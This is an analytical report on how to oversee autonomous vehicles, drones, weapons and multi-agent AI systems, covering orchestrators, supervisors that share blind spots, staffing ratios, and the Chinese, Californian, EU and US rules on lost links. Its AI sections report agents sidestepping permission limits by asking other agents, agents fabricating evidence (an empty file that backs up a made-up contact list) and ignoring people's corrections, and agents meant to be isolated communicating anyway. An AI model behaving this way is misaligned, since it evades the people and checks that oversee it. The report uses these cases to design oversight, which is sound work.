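Unlike a purely central or purely local system, a hybrid has to decide who is in charge, and it can get this wrong in two ways. The first error is to leave both sides in charge. Suppose the control room also counts 90 seconds, but starts when it receives the request, two seconds after the van sent it. For two seconds after the van's timer runs out, the operator can still approve a manoeuvre that the van has abandoned. The numbered request makes this harmless. The second error is to leave nobody in charge. An operator may see that a van is "handling it locally" while the van is waiting for an answer to a request that the network lost. The van's timer ends this wait, so the timer must not depend on the control room having received anything.

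Switching can also happen too often. If a robot leads a group whenever it detects at least three events, it may repeatedly form and dissolve the group as the number moves between two and three. Kelly and colleagues slowed the return to local control with a countdown that restarts each time a robot observes an event and runs faster for robots further from the root. The van could similarly wait for 30 seconds of good connection before it treats a lost link as restored. Waiting makes switching steadier, but it keeps the van in the wrong mode for longer after a real change.

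Perrow's supporters would expect such faults. *Accidents, Normal* notes Sagan's argument that backups and safety devices may do more harm than good, because each one adds new ways for parts to interact. Überlingen partly fits this pattern, because advice from TCAS, a safety device, combined fatally with a late order from the ground. But the remedy was a rule about which instruction takes precedence, and nobody concluded that aircraft would be safer without TCAS.

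Engineers can check many of these combinations before the vans go into service. In the blocked-road case, four messages matter: the request, the answer, a stop order and the van's report that it has stopped. Each can arrive on time, late or never, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. That is few enough for a model checker to examine them all, along with the different orders in which the messages can arrive. The check would not cover an operator misreading what they see, such as mistaking a hose for a strap in a blurred picture.

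Responsibility is harder to test. Suppose the operator approves the crossing from a picture three seconds old, the van judges the gap clear, and it hits a cyclist. The operator can say that the van should have checked for people, the software supplier can say that a human approved the manoeuvre, and the company can say that both followed its rules. The two crews over Überlingen had also followed their rules. The company can reduce the problem by making one person or team responsible in advance for each part of the decision: the operator for identifying the object, the software team for detecting the cyclist, and a named manager for the envelope and the order of precedence. The manager's part is the easiest to overlook, because the manager made that decision months earlier and does not appear in the crash log.

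## Does the same trade-off hold for AI agents made of software?

The delivery van's rules mostly deal with a link that might fail. Software agents usually run in data centres, where a message takes milliseconds and seldom goes missing. Newer agents use a language model. The model plans a step, and a surrounding program carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a database, then returns the result to the model, which plans the next step.

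Delay still matters for software agents, but it comes mainly from review. Suppose a company runs 200 agents, and each takes an action every ten seconds. Together they take 72,000 actions an hour. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 120 an hour, so checking them all would take 600 people. If a filter passes only 1% of the actions to human reviewers, six people can just about keep up, but only the filter checks the other 99%. If a supervisor needs ten minutes to notice that an agent has gone wrong, the agent will have taken another 60 actions by then.

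People also review less carefully when they have too much to review. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how reviewers come to trust the output too much, and how repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex. The framework suggests limiting each reviewer's load and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when requests exceed the limit. This prevents the kind of queue that built up for robotaxi operators, but it leaves some agents idle.

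Software agents are easier to stop, since a company can usually pause one halfway through a task without anything crashing. But pausing an agent does not undo a payment or an email it has already sent, and any agents it started may keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown on to every agent down the chain and giving each one a time limit, which works like an authority lease. Correlated failures are also more likely, because a company can run hundreds of copies of the same agent.

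### What teams of agents gain from an orchestrator

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an agent called the orchestrator splits up the task, hands out the parts and checks what comes back.
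- In a decentralised team, every agent exchanges messages with all the others in rounds of debate until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also message one another directly.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so a team of agents had to share the amount of computing that a single agent could use alone. The table gives average scores for five of the six sets.

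| Task | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | About 55% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | About 21% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | About 56% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

On the sixth set, which used a computer's command line, a single agent scored 34.4% and a centralised team 27.8%. The results for fixing software and for the command line are the least certain, because each combination attempted only 20 tasks.

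Financial analysis is easy to divide between agents. One agent can read the news about a merger, another the company's official filings and a third the effects on its operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. The steps in the Minecraft tasks, however, have to be done in order. In one example, a single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting it. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took no time to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages about unnecessary work used up budget that the agents needed for planning.

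Decentralised teams, whose agents debate as equals, needed almost as many turns on average as centralised teams (26.1 compared with 27.7). A single agent needed 7.2 and a hybrid team 44.3. The main comparison used teams of up to about four agents, so it did not test how well an orchestrator would coordinate hundreds.

Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could score more than about 45%. This result was the most robust in the statistical checks, although the office tasks were an exception, where a decentralised team improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can do more alone, so the gains from teamwork might well be smaller if the experiment were repeated with them.

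In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents developed web applications, and computing use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. In larger teams, the burden of coordination outweighed the gains. Kim and colleagues had earlier found a similar limit, with one Google model performing best in teams of seven. The later study does not replicate theirs, because it measured computing use per agent rather than performance.

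### How far do errors spread?

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised teams by 7.8 and centralised teams by 4.4. These factors are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra computing resulted from coordination failures. The researchers estimate that the number of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. It could not have risen 17-fold, because a single agent already failed at about 53% of its tasks. The error amplification factors also did not predict performance on their own once the analysis took other features of the teams into account.

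The types of error are more informative. Agents left out a fact they had established earlier at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from having any check at all, and a smaller part from having an orchestrator do the checking. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 3.2% in decentralised teams and 1.8% in centralised ones. This fits the earlier point that a hybrid adds faults of its own.

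None of these results measures oversight. An orchestrator that corrects another agent's arithmetic improves the answer, but a supervisor also has to detect and stop unwanted actions, including the orchestrator's own. A team of agents could score 63% on financial analysis and still send confidential files to the wrong person.

An experiment on oversight would plant harmful actions among ordinary ones, then measure how many the supervisor caught, how quickly it stopped them and whether an investigator could later work out what had happened. Reid and colleagues propose a similar test for human reviewers, in which a company slips known errors into the approval queue and compares what reviewers catch under their normal load with what they catch when they have plenty of time.

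### One orchestrator or many checks?

The argument for a central orchestrator is that it keeps one log and one set of permissions. When several agents share a task, each holds part of the reasoning, and an investigator may have to reconstruct what happened from many records. When permissions are scattered, an agent that is not allowed to make payments can ask one that is, and the second agent may treat the request as authorised. If every request goes through an orchestrator, it can record the request and refuse it.

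*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) makes this case for hospitals, where departments may each buy their own agents and lose track of them. It proposes a single register that names an owner for every agent, with central rules for access to patient data, an emergency stop and the removal of an agent's login details when it is retired. In the paper's simulations, this reduced incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance. The researchers chose the probabilities of incidents and of detection themselves, so the result follows from their assumptions and does not show how a real hospital would fare. About 80% of the benefit disappeared when the simulated hospitals stopped implementing the system partway through. The paper also warns that the overhead of central control does not grow in proportion to the number of agents.

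An orchestrator that handles every request can become a bottleneck. If it crashes, all the work stops, and if somebody tricks it, they may be able to use all its permissions. Distributed checks avoid this by restricting agents at each point where they can do damage. For example, a payment system can refuse any transfer above £1,000, whichever agent requests it and whether or not the orchestrator is working. Such a cap is a verifiable constraint, but it guarantees far less than the proofs about general AI that supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope for.

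A local guard is weak because it monitors only its own part of the system. Suppose ten agents each send £900 to the same account. If the guard checks one payment at a time, it approves all ten, and £9,000 leaves the company. A central log would reveal the pattern. Alternatively, the company could cap total spending at £1,000 without any communication by giving each of the ten agents a budget of £100. But then no agent could pay a bill of £150, even if the other nine had spent nothing. Local shields for robots were too cautious for the same reason.

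Reid and colleagues recommend controls that combine the two approaches. When one agent delegates to another, it passes on only the permissions the task needs, and the system rechecks the agent's authority at every sensitive action. The company still writes the rules centrally, but a mistaken or misled orchestrator cannot hand out more authority than it has.

### Supervisors that fail together

Since people cannot review every action, companies may use AI supervisors to watch other agents. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) objects that a supervisor built on a similar model can have the same biases as the agents it watches. Adding more supervisors of the same kind may not help, because they can all approve the same mistake.

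Some evidence suggests that models share mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If every question had four options and the models picked among the three wrong ones at random, they would agree only a third of the time.

A simple model shows what a shared fault does to a group of supervisors. Let c be the share of harmful actions that fall into a blind spot common to all of them. Each supervisor misses any other harmful action with probability q, independently of the rest. The share that gets past n supervisors is

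c + (1 − c)·qⁿ

With c = 6% and q = 4.3%, one supervisor misses about 10% of harmful actions. The table compares such supervisors with fully independent ones that also miss 10% each.

| Supervisors | Missed if they are independent | Missed if they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.0% |

The third similar supervisor hardly helps. The company could instead pair one AI supervisor with a crude check of a different kind, such as a fixed rule that blocks half of all harmful actions, including half of those in the blind spot. Together they would miss 5%, which is less than three similar supervisors miss.

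Bisconti and colleagues propose a similar remedy that uses diverse signals, observes the agents in several separate ways, and divides authority among the supervisors. For example, one supervisor might read the agents' messages while another compares the bank's records with what the agents reported. The supervisor that approves a payment would be unable to change the spending limit. The proposal is conceptual, and they did not test it.

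Using models from different companies gives only part of this protection. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. Four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which the other agents treated as proof that the list was real. They searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, until someone intervened.

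The agents ran on different models but relied on the same false evidence. A record of who created the file, and from what source, would have exposed the error more directly than another model reading the same folder. Mixing models can also reduce performance. In a small web research test, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams of mixed models scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. A company could probably avoid much of that loss by using a different model only for the supervisor.

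Supervisors that are designed to be separate also have to stay separate in operation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated. A company that relies on separation should therefore test whether its agents can communicate through shared files, accounts or other channels, and repeat the test whenever it gives them a new tool.

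### When agents belong to different organisations

All these arrangements assume that one organisation can set the rules for every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish this situation from two others, in which an organisation's agents deal with agents it does not govern.

| Setting | Who sets the common rules | Which agents the organisation can stop | Where the records are |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation | All of them | In its own systems |
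| Several organisations with a shared framework | The members, or a mediator such as a marketplace | Its own | Divided among the members, unless the framework requires shared logs |
| Open internet | No central body, though some may adopt voluntary standards | Its own | With whoever runs each agent |

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent orders 500 pumps from a supplier's sales agent through an online marketplace. The hospital's agent fills in the order's "deadline" field with the day the pumps must arrive, but the supplier's agent reads it as the day they must leave the warehouse. Both agents follow their instructions, and the pumps come late. The hospital's log shows a correct order and the supplier's log shows a punctual dispatch, so the mistake can't be found from either log alone.

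The hospital can stop its own agent in a second, but it cannot cancel a binding order on its own. It has to negotiate with the supplier or go through a formal dispute, which takes days or months. This adds a delay that faster review inside the hospital does not shorten.

A marketplace can restore some central control. It can set one definition of "deadline" for all its members, give each agent an identity tied to a responsible company, keep a common log and watch for patterns that no member could detect alone. Each company still makes its own decisions within those rules. On the open internet, nobody vouches for the other agent, so Reid and colleagues advise organisations to distrust it by default and to contain and verify every interaction.

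A company can enter one of these settings without planning to. If it builds an agent to serve human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the company has to deal with an agent it does not govern. There is still little evidence from practice because organisations rarely connected agents to one another by design, according to the Australian consultations in mid-2026.

Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report that a workshop of 30 experts concluded that the person responsible for overseeing an agent must be able to intervene, understand the situation, have the authority to act and have procedures to follow. When a task involves several organisations, these requirements can be split between different people. In the hospital example, the buyer has the authority to reject the order, but the supplier holds the log that shows what went wrong.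 Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that such divided responsibility fits poorly with the EU's AI Act.

### Central offices and departments

Authority is divided inside large organisations as well. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from six public bodies (three federal, two state and one municipal). These bodies usually had separate offices for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, some of which could veto a project. Project teams consulted these offices at certain points, such as when a project began or started to use a new kind of data. Oversight generally did not continue after approval.

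This system suits software that changes a few times a year, but an agent may take thousands of actions between two approvals. The officials also described the relationship between project teams and central offices as adversarial. Some teams cut back their plans before showing them to the office, so it never saw the original idea. Projects went more smoothly when specialists from both sides worked in one steering group.

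Schmitz and colleagues conclude that departments should do much of the daily oversight while a central office coordinates it. A benefits officer is more likely than a distant technical team to notice that an agent has misread a claim. But the officer may be busy, have little technical training and come to rely on the agent, so the researchers think some central oversight will probably have to remain. Central staff could run tests before launch and occasional audits, while departments monitor the agents at work.

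The evidence for this division is limited. All six officials had taken a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, and they mostly described how their organisations oversaw earlier digital projects. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the weaknesses of occasional approval than of how well departments would supervise agents. A fair test would give similar agents to departments with and without the power to intervene, then compare how many errors each arrangement caught and how quickly.

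## What do laws and standards require when the link to a supervisor fails?

The delivery company chose to make a named manager responsible for its vans' envelope, but a law can require this. Rules that apply when the link fails differ on whether a person has to be reachable, what the machine must do alone, what its maker must prove beforehand, and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

| Rule and status | Must a person be reachable? | What must the machine do alone? | What comes before use? | Who answers? |
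|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's GB 44721-2026, in force from 1 July 2027 | At Level 3, in the driver's seat | Reach a minimal risk condition | Safety case, audit and independent tests | The manufacturer, under a draft traffic law |
| California's vehicle rules, adopted April 2026 | Yes, within 30 seconds for emergency officials | Reach a minimal risk condition or make a controlled stop | Test miles and a safety case | The manufacturer, with no fixed penalty for a police notice |
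| Article 14 of the EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A person must be able to oversee the system in use | Halt safely when told to stop | Conformity assessment | The provider for the design, the user organisation for staffing |
| US Directive 3000.09, version of January 2023 | Not at every moment | End an attack that exceeds its limits, or ask the operator | Testing and, for some weapons, senior review | Commanders and operators |

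### China's rule against relying on remote help

China's standard covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 driving systems. At Level 3, a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within the conditions it is designed for. China published the standard on 30 July 2026, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, and the industry ministry announced it on 4 August.

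The draft that the ministry released for comment in June required a Level 4 system to manage risks by itself, without relying on remote assistance to drive (Internet Info Agency, 2026). Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), which relies on an AI-generated translation, describes an earlier draft that allowed remote assistance when the system could not cope, such as after a collision or a malfunction, or when a passenger requested it. That draft also required monitoring of communications and management of the information exchanged with remote assistants. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text, which came six weeks after the June draft.

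A ban on reliance is a sensible answer to a lost link, because a car that can drive without help can still reach the roadside when the network fails. It is less clear how the ban would apply to a car that drives itself but asks a person to confirm that it may cross a junction where the traffic lights are out, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco. If the car stands in the junction until the answer comes, it depends on that answer, even if the manufacturer calls it advice. Monitoring the link would not have exposed the problem, since a car can have a perfect connection to a control room where everyone is busy.

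For Level 3, the standard also requires manufacturers to equip the car to monitor whether the driver is ready and able to take over, according to Cheng (2026), in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*. The earlier draft required that a car be able to change lanes and stop where it would not obstruct traffic if its driver failed to take over. Specifying that outcome is more useful than simply instructing the car to stop, because a car that halted in the middle lane of a ring road, as some did in Wuhan, would have obeyed that instruction.

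Before launching a model, the manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that a 17-page appendix sets out the contents, including the system's architecture, its risks and the measures against them. SESEC describes three layers of checking: a review of the company's safety management, an audit of the safety documents, and third-party confirmation tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road.

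The test for the whole system is vaguer. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, but a human driver has no link to lose, so the comparison gives little guidance on how long a car may wait for an answer. Sidley also criticises the earlier draft for words such as "reasonable" and "sufficient". Such wording does not set verifiable constraints, and much will depend on how the approving authorities interpret it. Sidley notes that the draft's few numerical limits applied mostly to Level 3. The June draft gave already approved models until 1 August 2028 to comply.

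### How many people have to be on duty?

Chinese cities have gone further than the national standard by setting staffing ratios. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, summarises Shanghai's measures for test and demonstration vehicles, in effect since 30 October 2026. They require one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, or one for every three vehicles with approval. If a driverless vehicle is immobilised, the company must send staff to it within 15 minutes, which it can do without restoring the link to the car.

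A ratio of officers to cars limits how long a queue can grow. If every car asks for help at the same moment and each request takes 30 seconds, an officer with three cars reaches the last one after a minute. At Waymo's ratio of one agent to 43 cars, the last car waits 21 minutes. With a ratio of one to three, Waymo would need 1,000 officers on duty instead of 70. That ratio is reasonable for a trial, but it would remove much of the saving that makes a driverless service worth running.

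Chongqing's law, in force since 1 November 2026, expressly covers remote takeover by a safety officer through a cloud platform. This need not conflict with the national standard, because a city can allow remote takeover while the standard forbids manufacturers to build cars that need it.

Chinese law does not yet settle who is responsible for a traffic violation by a self-driving car. Under Article 97 of a draft traffic law, published for comment on 28 August 2026, the manufacturer or importer would have to deal with any violation committed while the driving system was active. A company that blamed something else would have to prove it. If a car lost its connection and blocked a tram, the manufacturer could probably not avoid responsibility by blaming the phone company, because the car's response to the lost connection is part of the driving system. Crash compensation follows other rules.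 Guidance that the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September still allows product-liability claims where a defect caused the crash, and lets courts order companies to hand over complete driving records.

### California's 30 seconds

California's rules rely more on people outside the company. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024 after complaints from San Francisco's emergency services, gave police and firefighters several ways to deal with a driverless car. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists them. A remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, and an official at the scene may move it or direct its movement. Officials can also send the manufacturer an emergency message telling it to keep its cars out of an area.

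The remote stop needs a working link to the vehicle. The message about a closed area needs two, one to the company and another from the company to each vehicle. An official can move a vehicle by hand without either kind of link, but has to know how, so the rules require each manufacturer to give first responders a plan that explains how to immobilise, disconnect and remove its vehicles.

Since 1 July 2026, manufacturers have had to staff a dedicated emergency line whenever their cars are on public roads and answer calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must have situational awareness of the vehicle. The 30-second limit also applies to a voice link between the car and remote staff. During the San Francisco blackout, one dispatcher's call to Waymo was on hold for 53 minutes. However, the new limit covers only answering, and an agent who picks up at once may still have no way to move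 a car that has lost its connection. The Assembly's account also mentions no time limit for answering requests from the cars themselves.

Remote assistants must now be trained and certified. Both they and remote operators need a valid driving licence, and operators must also have held one for three years and have no negligent-operator points on it. A foreign licence counts, so remote staff can work abroad. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the rules set no such limit for remote drivers of cars, even though a tired operator could meet a duty to be available and still be of little help.

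California requires a manufacturer to describe how its system, acting alone, reaches a minimal risk condition and how the car comes to a controlled stop if the system can't. The company must also complete 50,000 test miles with a driver before testing an ordinary car without one. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes the new safety-case requirements as more rigorous than before.

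Test miles provide little evidence about rare failures. A company could complete 50,000 miles without one dangerous response to a lost link, and the true rate could still be as high as one in about 16,700 miles, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would have about 240 such failures a week. A company therefore has to rely mainly on its safety case to show that its vehicles respond safely to a lost link.

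Manufacturers must now report immobilisations, including how long the car stood, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several cars stopped at once. Reporting simultaneous stops should make correlated failures easier to find. But a stop counts as an immobilisation only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that waits twenty minutes for advice and then drives off by itself seems not to count. In the blackout, there were 1,593 stops of two minutes or more and 63 known retrievals by hand. If only those 63 stops met the definition, the official count would include 4% of the 1,593.

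The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can now order a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a safety driver. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in 2023 it negotiated a voluntary halving of Cruise's fleet. A police officer who observes a violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The Assembly points out that the notice carries no specified penalty and that the police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may depend on the company to report itself.

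### Federal rules for drones

In the US, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations requires the remote pilot of a small drone to check the control link before take-off and to ensure that the drone will cause no undue hazard if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. The pilot can choose whether the drone hovers, lands or returns if the link fails. Large drones follow the lost-link procedure in their flight plan, which air traffic controllers can look up.

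In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed new rules, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Because the drones would mostly fly themselves, the rules would move responsibility from an individual pilot to the operating company, which would name a supervisor for its operations. This suits fleets better than Part 107 does, because a person watching thirty automated drones can't promise much about any one of them, while the company can take responsibility for how it programmed them all to behave when they lose their link.

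### Article 14 and the UN regulation on driving systems

The EU's AI Act covers software in many fields, and its Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The provider must design the system so that the overseer can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, disregard its output, and bring it to a stop in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

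Article 14 does not mention a lost connection. A stop button that works only over a network would satisfy its wording while the network is up but fail during a partition. Article 15, on robustness, is more relevant because it calls for systems to withstand faults and suggests backup or fail-safe plans. Together, the two articles support a design that halts safely without an order, though neither specifies how long the system should wait before halting.

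The Act also excludes military systems, and it mostly leaves the requirements for cars and aircraft to separate vehicle and aviation law. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties. They now apply to high-risk uses, such as decisions about jobs or public benefits, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

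Since a 2021 amendment, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a driverless vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition by itself if it loses its radio link to the human supervisor, which means stopping in the safest place it can reach. An inspector can test this easily, but a regional network failure would make all the driverless cars in the area try to stop at the same time.

In June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first worldwide regulation on automated driving. SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that China, the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Japan led the work. The regulation covers safety management, the safety case, testing and monitoring after launch. It takes effect through each country's own rules, and China's standard already includes the regulation's core requirements. A companion text, UN Regulation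 No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. In November 2026, seven of the parties asked for permission to prepare amendments to both texts, with final drafts due by January 2029.

Much of the detail about remote help is still in voluntary standards. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems* sets performance requirements and tests for remote monitoring, assistance and driving on fixed routes. It specifies which data the vehicle and the remote centre exchange but not the communication protocols, so a supplier could meet the standard and still have a poor link.

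### Weapons that lose contact

US Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in the country's weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to attack only targets that a person has chosen. The original 2012 directive's rule on lost communications applied specifically to such weapons on uncrewed platforms, and required that they not start choosing new targets when their link was degraded or lost.

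The rule allows a drone to finish an attack on a vehicle that its operator marked before the jamming began, as drones with the tracking modules used in Ukraine do. It bars the drone from picking a different vehicle. It does not solve the problem of a civilian car pulling up beside the target.

Weapons designed to select targets themselves must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If they cannot, they must break it off or request the operator's input, and without a link they must break it off. Most such weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The January 2023 revision kept this structure, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review for urgent military need. The time and area limits are more dependable than the review. They work much like an authority lease, and a weapon can enforce them on board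 with a clock and a position estimate, although jamming can corrupt the position estimate.

International rules are less developed. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft elements of an agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Its working text refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase is broad enough to be acceptable both to states that want a person to approve each attack and to states that consider limits set beforehand to be enough. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a stricter text.

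### Does it help to keep a person available who cannot answer in time?

A duty to keep somebody available improves safety only in events that leave that person time to act. Let W be the time left before harm occurs, m the average time to an answer, and f the chance that the link is dead. If answers arrive at random at a steady average rate, the share of events in which the person answers in time is

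(1 − f)·(1 − e^(−W/m))

The table uses an average answer time of 20 seconds on a normal day and nine minutes in an overload, with a 1% chance of a dead link in both cases.

| Time before harm | Normal day | Overload | Network down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds, a child runs into the road | 9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 1 minute, a fire engine approaches a stopped car | 94% | 10% | 0% |
| 10 minutes, water rises round a parked car | 99% | 66% | 0% |

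These are upper limits, since an answer in time can still be wrong. The duty is nearly worthless for the child, even in good conditions. It is valuable for the fire engine until the control room is overloaded, which is when such requests are most likely to come in large numbers.

The duty can also lead designers to build a car that requests help too often, because they know that a person is on call. Each request adds to the risk that the car will stand still in a junction. The duty can also direct blame at the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they could barely control, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An example is an operator who has two seconds to react to delayed video.

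This does not mean that the machine should always act alone. In October 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a good fallback, but the car did not recognise that she was underneath it. If it had waited for an answer, a person looking at the scene might well have noticed her. A stopped car can often wait for a remote supervisor, but a moving car seldom can.

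The better argument for keeping the duty is that a supervisor can limit the harm after the first crash. If a faulty update causes another of the forty vans to crash every five minutes, and a supervisor needs 12 minutes to notice the pattern and halt the fleet, two vans will crash but the supervisor may prevent the other 38 crashes. Someone also has to speak to the fire service, preserve the records and decide whether the vans may restart. Without the duty, a company could run its fleet overnight with no one able to do any of this, and an investigator might find that no identifiable person had made any decision. The cost of staffing also gives the company a reason to reduce the number of requests.

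However, accountability does not require blaming the person on call. China's draft traffic law holds the manufacturer responsible first, because it chose the software, the staffing and the fallback. The operator should answer only for decisions they had the time and information to make.

One tired person with a telephone can satisfy a requirement that "a human must be available". The controller on duty during the Überlingen collision was available in this sense. A useful rule would set a response time that inspectors can measure under overload. It would also require a safety case that does not rely on the person to handle events that end before that time has passed. California has set a response time for calls from emergency officials, and China's June draft barred Level 4 systems from relying on remote help to drive, but neither rule can replace the other.
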